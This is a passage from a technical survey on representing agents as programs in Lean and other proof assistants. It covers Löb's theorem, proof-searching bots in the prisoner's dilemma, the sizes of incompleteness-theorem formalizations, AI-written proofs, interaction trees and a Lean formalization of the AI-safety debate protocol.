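  | _ => none

theorem decode_code (a : Action) : decodeMove (moveCode a) = some a := by
  cases a <;> rfl
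```

The decoder for programs splits a number into components and calls itself on them, so the author must also prove that the components are smaller than the number.

Lean already had a type class for these three ingredients, and Carneiro built his library on it. A type class is a record that Lean looks up automatically from a type. Given encodings for numbers, pairs and optional values, Lean assembles one for optional pairs of numbers. The value `some (2, 3)` gets the code 12, one more than 11, the code for the pair. Only a new datatype such as `Prog` needs a new record.

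Encoding takes more work when facts about the codes must be proved inside the embedded formal system. Peano Arithmetic has no pairs or lists, so each operation on them needs an arithmetical formula, and its properties need proofs in Peano Arithmetic. Paulson avoided this by using a theory of hereditarily finite sets, which are finite sets whose elements are also hereditarily finite. Pairs and sequences are easy to build there, and he didn't have to develop number theory inside the embedded system. Saitou and Noguchi stayed with arithmetic, and complain that no encoding is canonical and that each one needs a lot of complicated, often ad hoc combinatorics.

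### Proving that helpers are computable

Lean accepts a function on numbers without any proof that a program in Mathlib's `Code` computes it. If a player uses the function, its author has to supply that proof before applying the recursion theorem. Here is the proof for the function that exchanges the encoded moves 1 and 0:

```lean
theorem swap_primrec : Primrec fun n : Nat => 1 - n :=
  Primrec.nat_sub.comp (Primrec.const 1) Primrec.id
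```

It rebuilds the function from subtraction, the constant 1 and the unchanged input.

Recursive helpers are harder. Suppose a player counts the cooperations in a list of past moves, such as [1, 1, 0]. A Lean programmer would write a short recursion on the list. A primitive recursive function has only loops whose number of rounds is fixed in advance. Carneiro's general method for lists keeps a pair, consisting of the result so far and the rest of the list:

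(0, [1, 1, 0]) → (1, [1, 0]) → (2, [0]) → (2, []).

Further rounds leave the pair unchanged, so the loop can run longer than needed. Carneiro uses the list's code as the number of rounds because the code is never smaller than the list's length. The list [1, 1, 0] has the code 18, so the loop takes 18 rounds to process three moves. This is wasteful, but the theorem is about computability, not speed.

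Carneiro also faced a circularity. Stating that a function on lists is primitive recursive requires an encoding of lists with a primitive recursive decoder, and he needed the theorem about loops to get such an encoding. He broke the circle by first proving the theorem for lists of numbers, where every number is the code of exactly one list.

Carneiro's library had 3,340 lines when he described it: 1,338 on primitive recursive functions, 730 on partial recursive functions, 918 on codes and their evaluators, and 354 on the halting problem and related results. The largest file consists mostly of ready-made lemmas for proofs like `swap_primrec`. Anyone who writes agents as Mathlib codes can reuse all of this and needs to write proofs only for their own helpers.

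### Fuel and adequacy

The evaluator `eval` needs no theorem about termination, because Lean accepts its definition as it stands. The fuelled evaluator `run` is of little use until someone has proved that extra fuel doesn't change an answer:

```lean
theorem run_mono (n : Nat) (me opp p : Prog) (a : Action)
    (h : run n me opp p = some a) : run (n + 1) me opp p = some a := by
  induction n generalizing me opp p a with
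  | zero => simp [run] at h
  | succ n ih =>
    cases p with
    | const b => simpa [run] using h
    | theirs =>
      simp only [run] at h ⊢
      exact ih _ _ _ _ h
    | ifC p q r =>
      simp only [run] at h ⊢
      cases hp : run n me opp p with
      | none => simp [hp] at h
      | some b =>
        rw [ih _ _ _ _ hp]
        rw [hp] at h
        cases b <;> exact ih _ _ _ _ h
```

The proof has one case for each constructor, so every extension of the language makes it longer. The full language of Duclaux and colleagues has ten constructors, and they also had to prove that their evaluator is monotone and that a program never plays two different actions in the same match.

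Fuel also complicates adequacy proofs. For the native function, it is enough to state that `mirror x = x` for every forecast. The corresponding theorem about `mirrorProg` has to mention the opponent's program and the amount of fuel:

```lean
theorem mirror_run (a : Action) (n : Nat) :
    run (n + 3) mirrorProg (.const a) mirrorProg = some a := by
  cases a <;> simp [run, mirrorProg]
```

This covers only constant opponents. For an arbitrary opponent, the theorem needs the assumption that the opponent returns a move against Mirror, and the fuel Mirror needs depends on how much the opponent needs.

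With proof search, adequacy also has to connect Lean with the embedded system. When a Lean theorem states that φ has a proof in S, and a sentence of S states the same thing in terms of codes, someone has to prove that the two agree. Paulson points out that the second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, can't be stated until the provability formula is defined. He compares the necessary definitions to a computer program many pages long.

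### Making a system reason about its own proofs

Löb's theorem, which explains why FairBot cooperates with itself, rests on three properties of provability:

1. If the system proves φ, it proves □φ.
2. The system proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
3. The system proves □φ → □□φ.

The third, internal necessitation, is the hardest because the system must prove a general statement about all its proofs of φ, not just check one given proof.

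Bailitis, Kirst and Forster (2025), in *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq*, explain the gap with the successor function. They assume a form of Church's thesis by which every function f on the natural numbers has a formula φ such that, for each number n, Peano Arithmetic proves that φ(n, y) holds exactly when y = f(n). For the successor function, Peano Arithmetic then proves φ(0, 1), φ(1, 2), φ(2, 3) and so on, one at a time, but the assumption doesn't give a proof in Peano Arithmetic of "φ(x, x + 1) for all x". A provability formula obtained from this assumption is therefore strong enough for the first incompleteness theorem but not for Löb's theorem.

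Writing the general proofs inside the system is unpleasant. Saitou and Noguchi describe it as working with a formal system inside a formal system inside a formal system. They mostly avoid this by using Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees that a sentence true in every model of a theory has a proof in that theory. They reason in Lean about an arbitrary model, using ordinary mathematics and automation, instead of constructing a derivation in arithmetic. They still need explicit formulas in a few places, such as the statement of the second incompleteness theorem.

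### Why one lemma took 96,000 lines

DupocBot searches only for proofs of up to k symbols, so a proof must be short enough for it to find. The completeness theorem gives no bound on proof length, so Duclaux and colleagues had to prove a quantitative version of the first property, which they call bounded inner necessitation. If φ has a proof of length at most ℓ, then S proves □_ℓ φ in at most P(ℓ) symbols, for a fixed polynomial P.

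Suppose d is a proof of φ with ℓ symbols. A proof of □_ℓ φ has to establish within S that the code of d lies below the bound B(ℓ), that each step of d follows a rule, and that d has at most ℓ symbols. S can do this only by calculating with codes, so every operation on syntax, such as substituting a term into a formula, becomes an arithmetic calculation with a proof of its own. The Lean formalization must include a bound on the length of each of these proofs. S must also be able to prove the lemma itself, uniformly in k, because Löb's argument takes place inside S.

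The resulting polynomial has degree 16, which is good enough for Löb's argument, but the thresholds could be enormous. If the proof that S has to verify had exactly log₂ k symbols and the bound were exactly the sixteenth power of that length, k would have to exceed about 2¹⁰⁹ before the bound fell below k.

The table breaks down the whole formalization, which also contains about 11,000 theorems and lemmas.

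| Step | Lines | Days with commits |
|---|---|---|
| The system S, program codes, the evaluator, and Löb's theorem with the lemma assumed | 23,000 | 4 |
| Bounded inner necessitation | 96,000 | 5 |
| Outcomes of the 78 pairs of programs | 20,000 | 8 |
| Players with partial information | 14,000 | 2 |
| Reading guide, renaming and audit | 6,000 | 5 |

The work took about two months, with commits on 23 days. The lemma accounts for 60% of the lines. Before proving it, Duclaux and colleagues had a development of 23,000 lines, in which they had proved that DupocBot cooperates with itself under a condition. They used the other 96,000 lines to remove that condition, which Critch and colleagues had assumed in a stronger form.

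### Buying Löb's theorem with assumptions

At the other extreme, *Löb's Theorem*, the Agda paper by Gross and colleagues, contains a twelve-line version. Its language has two ways of forming types, A → B and □A, and one term constructor. This constructor is Löb's theorem, and it turns a term f of type □X → X into a term `Löb f` of type X. The interpretation of `Löb f` applies the meaning of f to the syntax tree of `Löb f` itself.

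The twelve lines prove that Löb's theorem is safe to add as a rule, but they don't derive it from anything simpler. The argument extends to any richer language whose interpretation is local, meaning that Agda can interpret each constructor without looking at how its arguments were built. It doesn't establish whether a system such as Peano Arithmetic satisfies Löb's theorem.

A second version derives the theorem in about a hundred lines from other constructors:

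- a type-level quine, with conversions between the quine and its unfolded form;
- quotation, which turns a type or term into the code for its syntax tree;
- operations that add unused variables and substitute terms, together with the equations about them that the proof needs.

A constructor of this kind takes one line to declare and usually one more to interpret. In arithmetic, one would have to build a formula for it and prove its properties. The third group, for example, replaces lemmas like `rename_comp`. Gross and colleagues chose constructors over recursive definitions here because they were easier, though more verbose.

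A third version replaces the quine with simpler ingredients but still assumes quotation. Gross and colleagues left its code out of the paper because the language's lack of automatic simplification made it too long. They write that the remaining task is to formalize type theory with quotation and types of syntax trees constructed from ordinary inductive types rather than built in.

Bailitis and colleagues proved Löb's theorem in both Rocq and Isabelle. Their Rocq development, for arithmetic, is 2,600 lines long and assumes the three properties of provability and their form of Church's thesis. They also proved the first two properties for a concrete provability formula, with about 400 lines for the second alone, and left the third, internal necessitation, for future work. To make these proofs easier, they extended Peano Arithmetic with symbols for operations on lists, since a proof is a list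 of formulas. In Isabelle, Paulson had already proved all three properties, so they proved Löb's theorem in 100 lines with no axioms.

### Comparing the line counts

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem provides the best comparison, because several people have mechanized it independently. It states that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic can neither prove nor refute some sentence. Paulson gives 20,000 lines for Shankar's 1986 proof, 47,000 for O'Connor's and 4,400 for Harrison's. *Essential Incompleteness of Arithmetic Verified by Coq*, O'Connor's own paper, reports 7,036 lines of specifications and 37,906 lines of proof, excluding the standard libraries and a library on prime numbers.

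Paulson's proofs of both incompleteness theorems take about 12,400 lines, roughly 7,700 for the first theorem and 4,600 for the second. This total excludes 2,700 lines on the theory of finite sets. In a companion paper for logicians, *A Machine-Assisted Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* (2021), he attributes the project's difficulty chiefly to its size.

| Development | Lines | What the count covers |
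|---|---|---|
| **Shankar** | 20,000 | First incompleteness theorem, for finite sets |
| **O'Connor** | 44,942 | First incompleteness theorem, for arithmetic; libraries excluded |
| **Harrison** | 4,400 | First incompleteness theorem, for arithmetic |
| **Paulson** | 12,400 | Both incompleteness theorems, for finite sets; set theory excluded |
| **Bailitis and colleagues, Rocq** | 2,600 | Löb's theorem with the properties of provability assumed, and partial proofs of them |
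| **Bailitis and colleagues, Isabelle** | 100 | Löb's theorem on top of Paulson's work |
| ***Löb’s Theorem*, Agda** | 12 or about 100 | Löb's theorem as a rule, or derived from a built-in quine |
| **Carneiro** | 3,340 | Programs as numbers, evaluators, recursion theorem, Rice's theorem; no provability |
| **Duclaux and colleagues** | 159,000 | Bounded Löb's theorem without assumptions, and the outcomes of the games; Foundation excluded |

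The line counts in the first and third rows differ by a factor of more than four, and those in the second and third by a factor of ten, for essentially the same theorem. So a line count depends as much on the proof assistant, its libraries and the author's style as on the mathematics. Comparisons within one project are more reliable. In the Lean project, bounding proof lengths took four times as many lines as everything needed for the conditional theorem. In Isabelle, Löb's theorem took less than 1% as many lines as its foundations.

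An author can therefore avoid most of the work by assuming the properties of provability, as long as the theorem states those assumptions. But an assumption may be false for the intended system. For S, the Lean proof establishes a weaker bound than the one Critch and colleagues assumed, and only rechecking the argument could show whether their theorem still held with the weaker bound.

### What AI provers change

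Language-model agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines. Duclaux and colleagues designed the definitions, statements and architecture, and used agents built on Anthropic's Claude models for the proofs. The lemma's 96,000 lines were committed on only five days, at about 19,000 lines per day. Nobody writes proofs by hand at that speed, so line counts from before and after agents began writing proofs reflect different amounts of human effort.

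Saitou and Noguchi's work provides a rough baseline for proof effort. Between 2023 and 2025, they mechanized both incompleteness theorems and Solovay's theorem, which identifies the exact modal logic of provability, without any AI-generated code. They finished the incompleteness theorems in September 2024 and Solovay's theorem in April 2025. Duclaux and colleagues needed two months for a much larger development, but they could start from Saitou and Noguchi's library.

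The pipeline in *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* starts from descriptions of strategies in ordinary language, and it reproved 40 of the library's 45 outcome theorems. This is a favourable test, because people had already proved every theorem and built the library around the same programs. But outcome theorems are the kind of work that grows fastest, since a library of n programs has n(n + 1)/2 pairings and a tenth program would add ten theorems.

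AI systems can also build the background libraries. In *AutoformBot*, Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026) used thousands of language-model agents to formalize 26 mathematics textbooks in Lean, producing more than 45,000 declarations and 500,000 lines. They conclude that formalizing the core of graduate mathematics is now technically and economically feasible. This makes it realistic to fill gaps in the libraries needed to formalize agents, such as the missing step counts for Mathlib's programs.

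These results weaken the traditional argument for shallow embeddings. Avoiding 96,000 lines was a decisive reason to choose a shallow embedding when people had to write them, but it matters much less if agents can write them in a few weeks and Lean's kernel checks the result.

### What people still have to check

The kernel checks that a proof establishes its theorem, whoever wrote it. It cannot check that the definitions in the theorem mean what the author intended, and a deep embedding has many more definitions than a shallow one. To trust `defect_dominant`, a reader has to understand the payoff table and one inequality. For the results on DupocBot, Duclaux and colleagues list ten definitions as their trusted base. Three describe the system S, covering its language and axioms, the length of a proof, and the formula for bounded provability. Another three cover the codes of programs and the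 expressions that sentences use to refer to a program or to another formula. The other four specify how a player's claim becomes a formula, which sentence a search consults, how simulated programs refer to the players, and what a program plays.

These ten rest on Foundation's definitions of formulas and derivations, which the reader also has to trust. To make the ten easier to read, Duclaux and colleagues restate them for the ordinary natural numbers in one file, and the compiler checks that each restatement matches the original. The build also checks that outcome theorems follow a fixed format, and a census checks for axioms beyond Lean's standard three.

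The length of a proof includes an extra count of the symbols in each term used to prove an existence claim, even though the term usually appears in the previous step as well. The extra count keeps a search up to k symbols finite. It is needed because the term doesn't appear in the previous step if the claim never mentions its variable, as in "there is an x such that 0 = 0". Without the extra count, this sentence would have infinitely many proofs of the same length, one for each choice of x.

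A mistake in a player's definition can be even harder to notice. Here is DupocBot with `self` and `opp` exchanged in the claim:

```lean
def swapped (k : Nat) : Player :=
  .search k (.plays .self .opp .C) (.const .C) (.const .D)
```

This player cooperates if it finds a proof that it itself cooperates. By the bounded form of Löb's theorem, it cooperates with every opponent once k is large enough. Two copies therefore cooperate with each other, which is the best-known theorem about DupocBot, and Lean would accept a proof of it for this player too. But any opponent can exploit this player, because its cooperation doesn't depend on what the opponent does.

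A second theorem with a known answer exposes the mistake. DupocBot defects against DefectBot for every k, but `swapped` cooperates with DefectBot for large k, so an AI prover asked to prove that `swapped` defects for every k would fail. Choosing such tests requires knowing what DupocBot is for, which is not written in its code.

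## Representations between function and syntax

Several representations fall between a plain function and a complete programming language. They keep most of an agent as native code and represent only part of it as data.

| Representation | What stays a native function | What becomes syntax |
|---|---|---|
| **Function with a computability proof** | the whole agent | nothing |
| **Generated program** | the agent as its author wrote it | a program that a tool derives from it |
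| **Tree of calls** | everything between two calls | the calls |
| **Function with a construction record** | the agent's behaviour | the steps that built the function |
| **Separate type of code** | agents that only act | agents that others may read |

### A function with a proof that a code exists

A total function satisfies Mathlib's predicate `Computable` if some program in `Code` computes it. An author can bundle a player with a proof of this:

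```lean
structure Certified where
  act        : Nat → Nat
  computable : Computable act
```

A certified player maps its opponent's code to a move, but its author writes it as an ordinary Lean function. The proof that certifies the player allows theorems that hold for programs but fail for arbitrary functions. For example, no certified player returns 1 for exactly those programs that halt when given their own code, although such a function can be defined in Lean.

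The cost is a computability proof like the one for `sameCode`. Among the lemmas in Mathlib's *The partial recursive functions* is `Computable.of_eq`, which transfers such a proof to any function with the same outputs. The predicate is therefore extensional, and an opponent learns nothing from it about the player's text:

```lean
theorem same_certified (a b : Certified)
    (h : ∀ n, a.act n = b.act n) : a = b := by
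  obtain ⟨f, hf⟩ := a
  obtain ⟨g, hg⟩ := b
  obtain rfl : f = g := funext h
  rfl
```

Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so certified players with equal outputs are equal. The choice axiom can assign a code to each player, but equal players get the same code. No program could compute this assignment from the players' own codes, because comparing the assigned codes would decide whether two total programs always agree.

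To let opponents read the code, the author has to store it:

```lean
structure Coded where
  act    : Nat → Nat
  code   : Code
  agrees : ∀ n, code.eval n = Part.some (act n)
```

*Partial Functions and Recursion in Univalent Type Theory* (2020) similarly treats computability as structure that comes with a function. Proofs about a coded player's behaviour can use `act`, while opponents read `code`. But someone must also write the program and prove that it agrees with the function.

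Knowing only that a function has a code is sometimes useful. Suppose a player simulates two opponents and acts on whichever answer comes first. Carneiro points out that no constructive operation on two `Part` values returns an answer whenever at least one of them contains one. But if both simulations are partial recursive, each has a code, and a program can run the two codes with more and more fuel until one returns an answer. Carneiro proved that the combined function is also partial recursive.

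### Generating the program automatically

The function `reify` produces a program for any function from forecasts to actions by trying both forecasts. If a function has infinitely many possible inputs, a tool can't try them all and has to read the function's definition. Yannick Forster and Fabian Kunze built such a tool for Rocq. It translates functions into a small lambda calculus, proves each translation correct, and helps to prove bounds on the number of steps. The CakeML project has a similar tool that translates functions from the proof assistant HOL4 into a dialect of the programming language ML.

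The basic technique is to prove one lemma for each construct of the target language. For `Prog`, the lemma for branching looks like this:

```lean
structure Compiled (f : Action → Action) where
  prog : Prog
  ok   : ∀ x, eval prog x = f x

def branch (f g h : Action → Action) (x : Action) : Action :=
  match f x with
  | .C => g x
  | .D => h x

def Compiled.ifC {f g h : Action → Action} (a : Compiled f)
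    (b : Compiled g) (c : Compiled h) : Compiled (branch f g h) where
  prog := .ifC a.prog b.prog c.prog
  ok x := by
    simp only [eval, branch, a.ok]
    cases f x
    · exact b.ok x
    · exact c.ok x
```

Given programs for three functions, `Compiled.ifC` builds a program that branches between them, together with its adequacy proof. A translator goes through a definition and applies the matching lemma at each step. For Mirror it finds a case distinction on the forecast with a constant in each branch:

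```lean
def compiledMirror :
    Compiled (branch (fun x => x) (fun _ => .C) (fun _ => .D)) :=
  .ifC ⟨.theirs, fun _ => rfl⟩ ⟨.const .C, fun _ => rfl⟩
    ⟨.const .D, fun _ => rfl⟩

example : compiledMirror.prog = mirrorProg := rfl
```

As with tactics, the kernel checks the resulting proof. *Code Generation via Meta-programming in Dependently Typed Proof Assistants* gives this as a reason why users have little need for verified metaprograms. Bouverot-Dupuis and Forster wrote the same small code generator seven times, using frameworks in Rocq, Agda and Lean. Representing bound variables repeatedly caused trouble. Generating recursive functions in Lean 4 was so hard that their version supports fewer features than the others. They also note that there are many tools for generating routine code but few people use them.

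Once the program exists, an author can state everything a deep embedding allows, including claims about the program's length. Like `sameText`, the translator works only on named definitions, so a player can't apply it to an opponent received as a function. The translator also fails on definitions the target language can't express, such as the noncomputable `behavesLike`.

### Worlds as trees of calls

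For surgery, the only syntax that matters is the places where a world calls the agent. A world can therefore be a tree that has a node for each call and native functions everywhere else:

```lean
inductive Caller where
  | predictor
  | player

inductive Tree (α : Type) where
  | done : α → Tree α
  | call : Caller → (Choice → Tree α) → Tree α

def tree1 : Tree Nat :=
  .call .predictor fun p => .call .player fun c => .done (newcomb c p)

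def tree2 : Tree Nat :=
  .call .player fun c => .done (newcomb c .one)
```

A `call` node contains a label and a continuation, which is a Lean function from the agent's answer to the rest of the tree. In `tree1`, the predictor runs the agent, and then the agent chooses. In `tree2`, the prediction is fixed. Neither tree mentions a particular agent. An interpreter supplies the answers:

```lean
def interp {α : Type} (answer : Caller → Choice) : Tree α → α
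  | .done r   => r
  | .call w k => interp answer (k (answer w))

def actual     : Caller → Choice := fun _ => .one
def functional : Caller → Choice := fun _ => .two
def causal     : Caller → Choice
  | .predictor => .one
  | .player    => .two

example : interp actual tree1 = 1000000  := rfl
example : interp functional tree1 = 1000 := rfl
example : interp causal tree1 = 1001000  := rfl
```

The world stays the same in all three examples. Functional decision theory evaluates two-boxing by changing the answer at every call, whereas causal decision theory changes it only at the player's own choice. In `tree2`, both changes give 1,001,000.

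An interpreter can also do more than supply one answer. The next one makes the predictor right in 99 of 100 cases and adds up the payoffs:

```lean
def total (c : Choice) : Tree Nat → Nat
  | .done r            => r
  | .call .player k    => total c (k c)
  | .call .predictor k => 99 * total c (k c) + total c (k (other c))

example : total .one tree1 = 99000000 := rfl
example : total .two tree1 = 1100000  := rfl
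```

Dividing by 100 gives the expected payoffs of 990,000 and 11,000 from the argument for one-boxing. (The division is right for `tree1` because it has one predictor call on every path.)

The price is that a tree records calls and nothing else. World 3, in which the predictor computes "the opposite of two-boxing", becomes the same tree as World 2:

```lean
def tree3 : Tree Nat :=
  .call .player fun c => .done (newcomb c (other .two))

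example : tree2 = tree3 := rfl
```

The corresponding world programs `prog2` and `prog3` differed in syntax, although `surgery` handled them the same way. A rule for finding rewritten copies of the agent could be stated for world programs but not for trees.

Trees distinguish the two unconditional cooperators, at least when forecasting means running the opponent. `coopB` has a call node because it computes the forecast, and `coopA` has none. But two players that make the same calls and treat the answers alike are equal, even if the code between the calls differs.

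### Interaction trees and endless simulation

`Tree` is a simple free monad. *Domain Theory Meets Interaction Trees in Rocq* (2026) describes a free monad as all the terms built from a set of operations, without an interpretation. *Choice Trees* (2022) explains how to build an interpreter in stages, giving meaning to one kind of operation at a time. A formalization could therefore interpret the calls to the agent first and the predictor's random errors later.

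An inductive tree can't describe a computation that goes on forever. Xia, Zakowski and colleagues (2019), in *Interaction Trees*, removed this restriction in Rocq by making the type coinductive, which allows infinite trees. They have three constructors: `Ret` ends with a result, `Vis` performs a visible event and continues with the answer, and `Tau` takes a silent step. A computation that does nothing forever is then an infinite chain of `Tau` nodes:

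spin = Tau spin.

Mirror's match against itself could be such a chain, with one silent step for each simulation. The definitions need no fuel and can still be turned into running programs.

Coinduction has its own drawbacks. Rocq accepts an infinite definition only if a finite amount of work always produces the next constructor, which is one reason for the silent `Tau` steps. Two trees that differ only in finite runs of these steps should count as the same, so proofs use a weaker relation than equality. Xia and colleagues also describe Rocq's support for coinductive proofs as notoriously limited, although their library hides most of it from users. *Domain Theory Meets Interaction Trees in Rocq* avoids Rocq's coinductive features, so that equivalent programs compute equal results.

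*HITrees* (Fadaei Ayyam and Sammler, 2025) defines a version of interaction trees in Lean as an inductive type, with recursion as one of the available operations. Operations can also take or return whole trees, so an agent could submit a program to a predictor and ask what it would do. The obvious definition fails the same positivity check as `Agent`, because in ordinary interaction trees the type of an answer depends on the question, and here a question can contain trees. *HITrees* makes the question and answer types independent and checks at run time that the answer fits the question. An operation that should return a tree returns an identifier instead, and another operation runs the tree with that identifier. The identifier is similar to a program's code, except that it can only be used to run the program.

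### Counting queries in the debate formalization

Google DeepMind's Lean formalization of debate represents its players as trees. In debate, an approach to AI safety, two AI systems argue about a claim in front of a judge who couldn't settle it alone. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) developed versions in which both the debaters and the judge have limited computing power, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. The Lean theorem concerns a debate about the result of a randomized computation that queries an oracle (Reservoir, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*). Small changes to the oracle's probabilities must have proportionally small effects on the result.

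Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, posted the central definitions. The type `Comp` has three constructors. One returns a result, one draws a random value and continues, and one sends a string of bits to an oracle and has a separate continuation for each of the two possible answers. At every step of the protocol:

1. Alice, who has seen the bits so far, names a probability for the next bit.
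2. Bob accepts or rejects this probability.
3. If Bob accepts, the protocol draws the bit with Alice's probability and continues.
4. If Bob rejects, the verifier Vera decides the debate and it ends.

Each player is a native function that takes the bits so far and returns a `Comp` tree. Bob and Vera also receive Alice's probability. Vera acts at most once, which keeps her work small.

The theorem has to limit the players' work. If the oracle were an ordinary argument, functions that consult it once or a thousand times would be equal whenever their outputs agreed. Irving's comment in the code explains that the computation doesn't know the oracle, which makes it possible to model the number of queries. The same count for the Newcomb trees is:

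```lean
def calls {α : Type} (answer : Caller → Choice) : Tree α → Nat
  | .done _   => 0
  | .call w k => calls answer (k (answer w)) + 1

example : calls actual tree1 = 2 ∧ calls actual tree2 = 1 := ⟨rfl, rfl⟩
```

According to Irving, the proof conceptually needs only one oracle, but separate oracle names make it possible to count each player's queries. Future results might use additional oracles for machine heuristics that people lack.

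Between oracle queries, the players can apply any function, even a noncomputable one. The Lean theorem therefore limits the number of queries they make, but not their computation time or memory use.

A simpler way to count a function's steps is to have it return the count along with its result. *CSLib* (Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026), a Lean library for computer science, does this with a type called `TimeM`, which was used to prove that merge sort needs at most n · ⌈log₂ n⌉ comparisons for a list of length n. Whoever writes the function marks each counted step by hand, so a forgotten mark makes a player look faster than it is. Barrett and colleagues add that the method can't directly prove that every algorithm for a problem needs at least a certain amount of time. In a tree, the player can get an answer only through a query node, so every query is counted.

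Cryptographers had similar reasons for separating a program from its oracle. In *The Foundational Cryptography Framework* (2014), an attacker is a program with query nodes, and the oracle keeps a state that the attacker can't inspect or change. Another constructor runs a program with a different oracle, which may itself query the original one. With this constructor, a world could run an agent in a simulation and answer its queries there. *Game Hopping in Lean* (2026) describes how to prove that two oracles are interchangeable by mapping the states of one to the states of the other and showing that the map relates the initial states and commutes with every query. For agents, such a proof would show that a predictor's model of an agent is a perfect substitute for the agent in every world that only queries it, even if the two work differently inside.

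### Functions that carry a record of their construction

In what they call a deeper shallow embedding, Prinz and colleagues start with native functions and define a datatype that records how each function was built. For players it looks like this:

```lean
inductive Built : (Action → Action) → Type where
  | const (a : Action) : Built (fun _ => a)
  | theirs : Built (fun x => x)
  | ifC {f g h : Action → Action} :
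      Built f → Built g → Built h → Built (branch f g h)

def Built.size {f : Action → Action} : Built f → Nat
  | .const _   => 1
  | .theirs    => 1
  | .ifC p q r => p.size + q.size + r.size + 1
```

An element of `Built f` is a record of one way to build `f`. The function appears in the record's type, so there is no evaluator and no adequacy proof. The records of the two unconditional cooperators have sizes 1 and 4, the lengths that led to a contradiction when `codeLength` measured functions. These sizes cause no contradiction here because `size` measures records, and one function can have several records.

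Prinz and colleagues applied the technique in Agda to a language with dependent types, where types can mention values. A full deep embedding of such a language is very difficult, partly because the programmer has to convert terms between types that are equal but written differently. Agda does this automatically for native types. Prinz and colleagues used the records to translate terms into JavaScript, give variables names, and check whether a term uses each variable at most once. This last check would also work for agents, for example in proving a theorem about all players that consult their forecast at most once.

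This representation makes it hard to match on a record whose function is already partly known. To simplify a program, Prinz and colleagues had to recognize a function abstraction in a position where the term's type was known to be a function type. Agda couldn't do the match, because equal function types need not have equal input and output types. They solved this by replacing Agda's types with a datatype of type codes and assuming function extensionality. In Lean, `size` avoids the problem because it works for an arbitrary `f`.

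The functions inside the records must also be total Lean functions of the right type. A player that runs its opponent's code still needs a different representation.

### Linking a deep and a shallow version

An author can also keep both embeddings and prove that they agree. The modal agents of Barasz and colleagues are a natural example, since formulas describe them and the shallow operator `Box` gives the meaning of provability:

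```lean
inductive Modal where
  | bot : Modal
  | imp : Modal → Modal → Modal
  | box : Modal → Modal

def toLevels : Modal → Nat → Prop
  | .bot     => fun _ => False
  | .imp p q => fun n => toLevels p n → toLevels q n
  | .box p   => Box (toLevels p)

example (p : Modal) (h : ∀ n, toLevels (.imp (.box p) p) n) (n : Nat) :
    toLevels p n := loeb (toLevels p) h n
```

The last statement holds for every formula `p`, and its proof is the existing theorem `loeb` about functions. Definitions such as a formula's length can use the datatype, and proofs about a particular match can use the levels.

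*Faithful Logic Embeddings in HOL* (Benzmüller, 2025) embeds modal logic in Isabelle/HOL in three ways. In modal logic, □φ is true in a world if φ is true in all worlds accessible from it. (In `Box`, the worlds are levels, and the lower levels are accessible.) The deep version has a datatype of formulas. In the heavy shallow version, a formula is a function of the set of worlds, the accessibility relation, the assignment of truth values and the current world. The light shallow version keeps only the current world as an argument and treats the rest as fixed. Isabelle proved automatically, by induction on formulas, that the three versions agree.

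Having all three made it possible to compare them on the same problems. Isabelle's proof search tool, Sledgehammer, ran with a 30-second limit on 38 true statements:

| Embedding | Proofs found |
|---|---|
| **Light shallow** | 36 |
| **Heavy shallow** | 34 |
| **Deep** | 32 |

The prover found no proofs for the examples about Löb's axiom, □(□φ → φ) → □φ, when it used the deep version. With the light version it proved, among other things, that the axiom holds if accessibility is transitive and has no infinite chains. The gap comes partly from definitions that the prover has to unfold. In another test with ten formulas, the deep version produced the most proofs once Isabelle had simplified the problems.

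These links were easy to prove because modal logic has few constructs and every formula has a truth value in every world. For programs that may run forever, the link is an adequacy proof that uses fuel.

### Types of code

Some type theories have a separate type □A for code of type A. In Lean, `Prog` already plays this role for players. A theory with □ provides such a type for its own programs, so users don't have to define a language. They can run code, which goes from □A to A, but the theory avoids the conflict between quotation and function extensionality by having no general operation from A to □A.

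G. A. Kavvos, who co-wrote *Deeper Shallow Embeddings*, designed a language of this kind called iPCF. It has a rule that resembles Löb's theorem. The rule turns a program of type A that uses a variable of type □A into a program of type A in which the variable stands for the program's own code. CliqueBot needs this rule, which is a typed form of Kleene's recursion theorem. But iPCF programs may run forever, so iPCF can't serve as a logic.

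Jason Hu and Brigitte Pientka developed theories that support proofs and let programs match on the structure of code. These theories sort programs into layers, and a program can analyze only code from a lower layer. If a player reads its opponent's code, the opponent therefore can't read the player's. `Level` imposed the same restriction on native functions, but here the player sees how its opponent is written.

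### Treating every function as computable

Synthetic computability theory does without codes for most purposes. In Rocq without added axioms, every definable function is computable, so a problem counts as decidable if some function to the Booleans decides it. This removes the need for a machine model and for proofs like `swap_primrec`. To prove that a problem is undecidable, one usually adds an axiom, related to Church's thesis, that provides an enumeration of the computable functions.

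This approach suits theorems about what any player could find out, such as the impossibility of cooperating with exactly the opponents that cooperate back. It is less useful for CliqueBot because the author never writes the codes and the axiom doesn't fix which code belongs to a particular text.

In standard Lean, this definition of decidability becomes trivial, because the choice axiom supplies a deciding function for every property, as it did for `behavesLike`:

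```lean
open Classical in
theorem all_decidable (P : Nat → Prop) :
    ∃ f : Nat → Bool, ∀ n, f n = true ↔ P n :=
  ⟨fun n => decide (P n), fun n => by simp⟩
```

An author who works in Lean therefore has to use `Computable` or explicit codes to state what a player can't compute.
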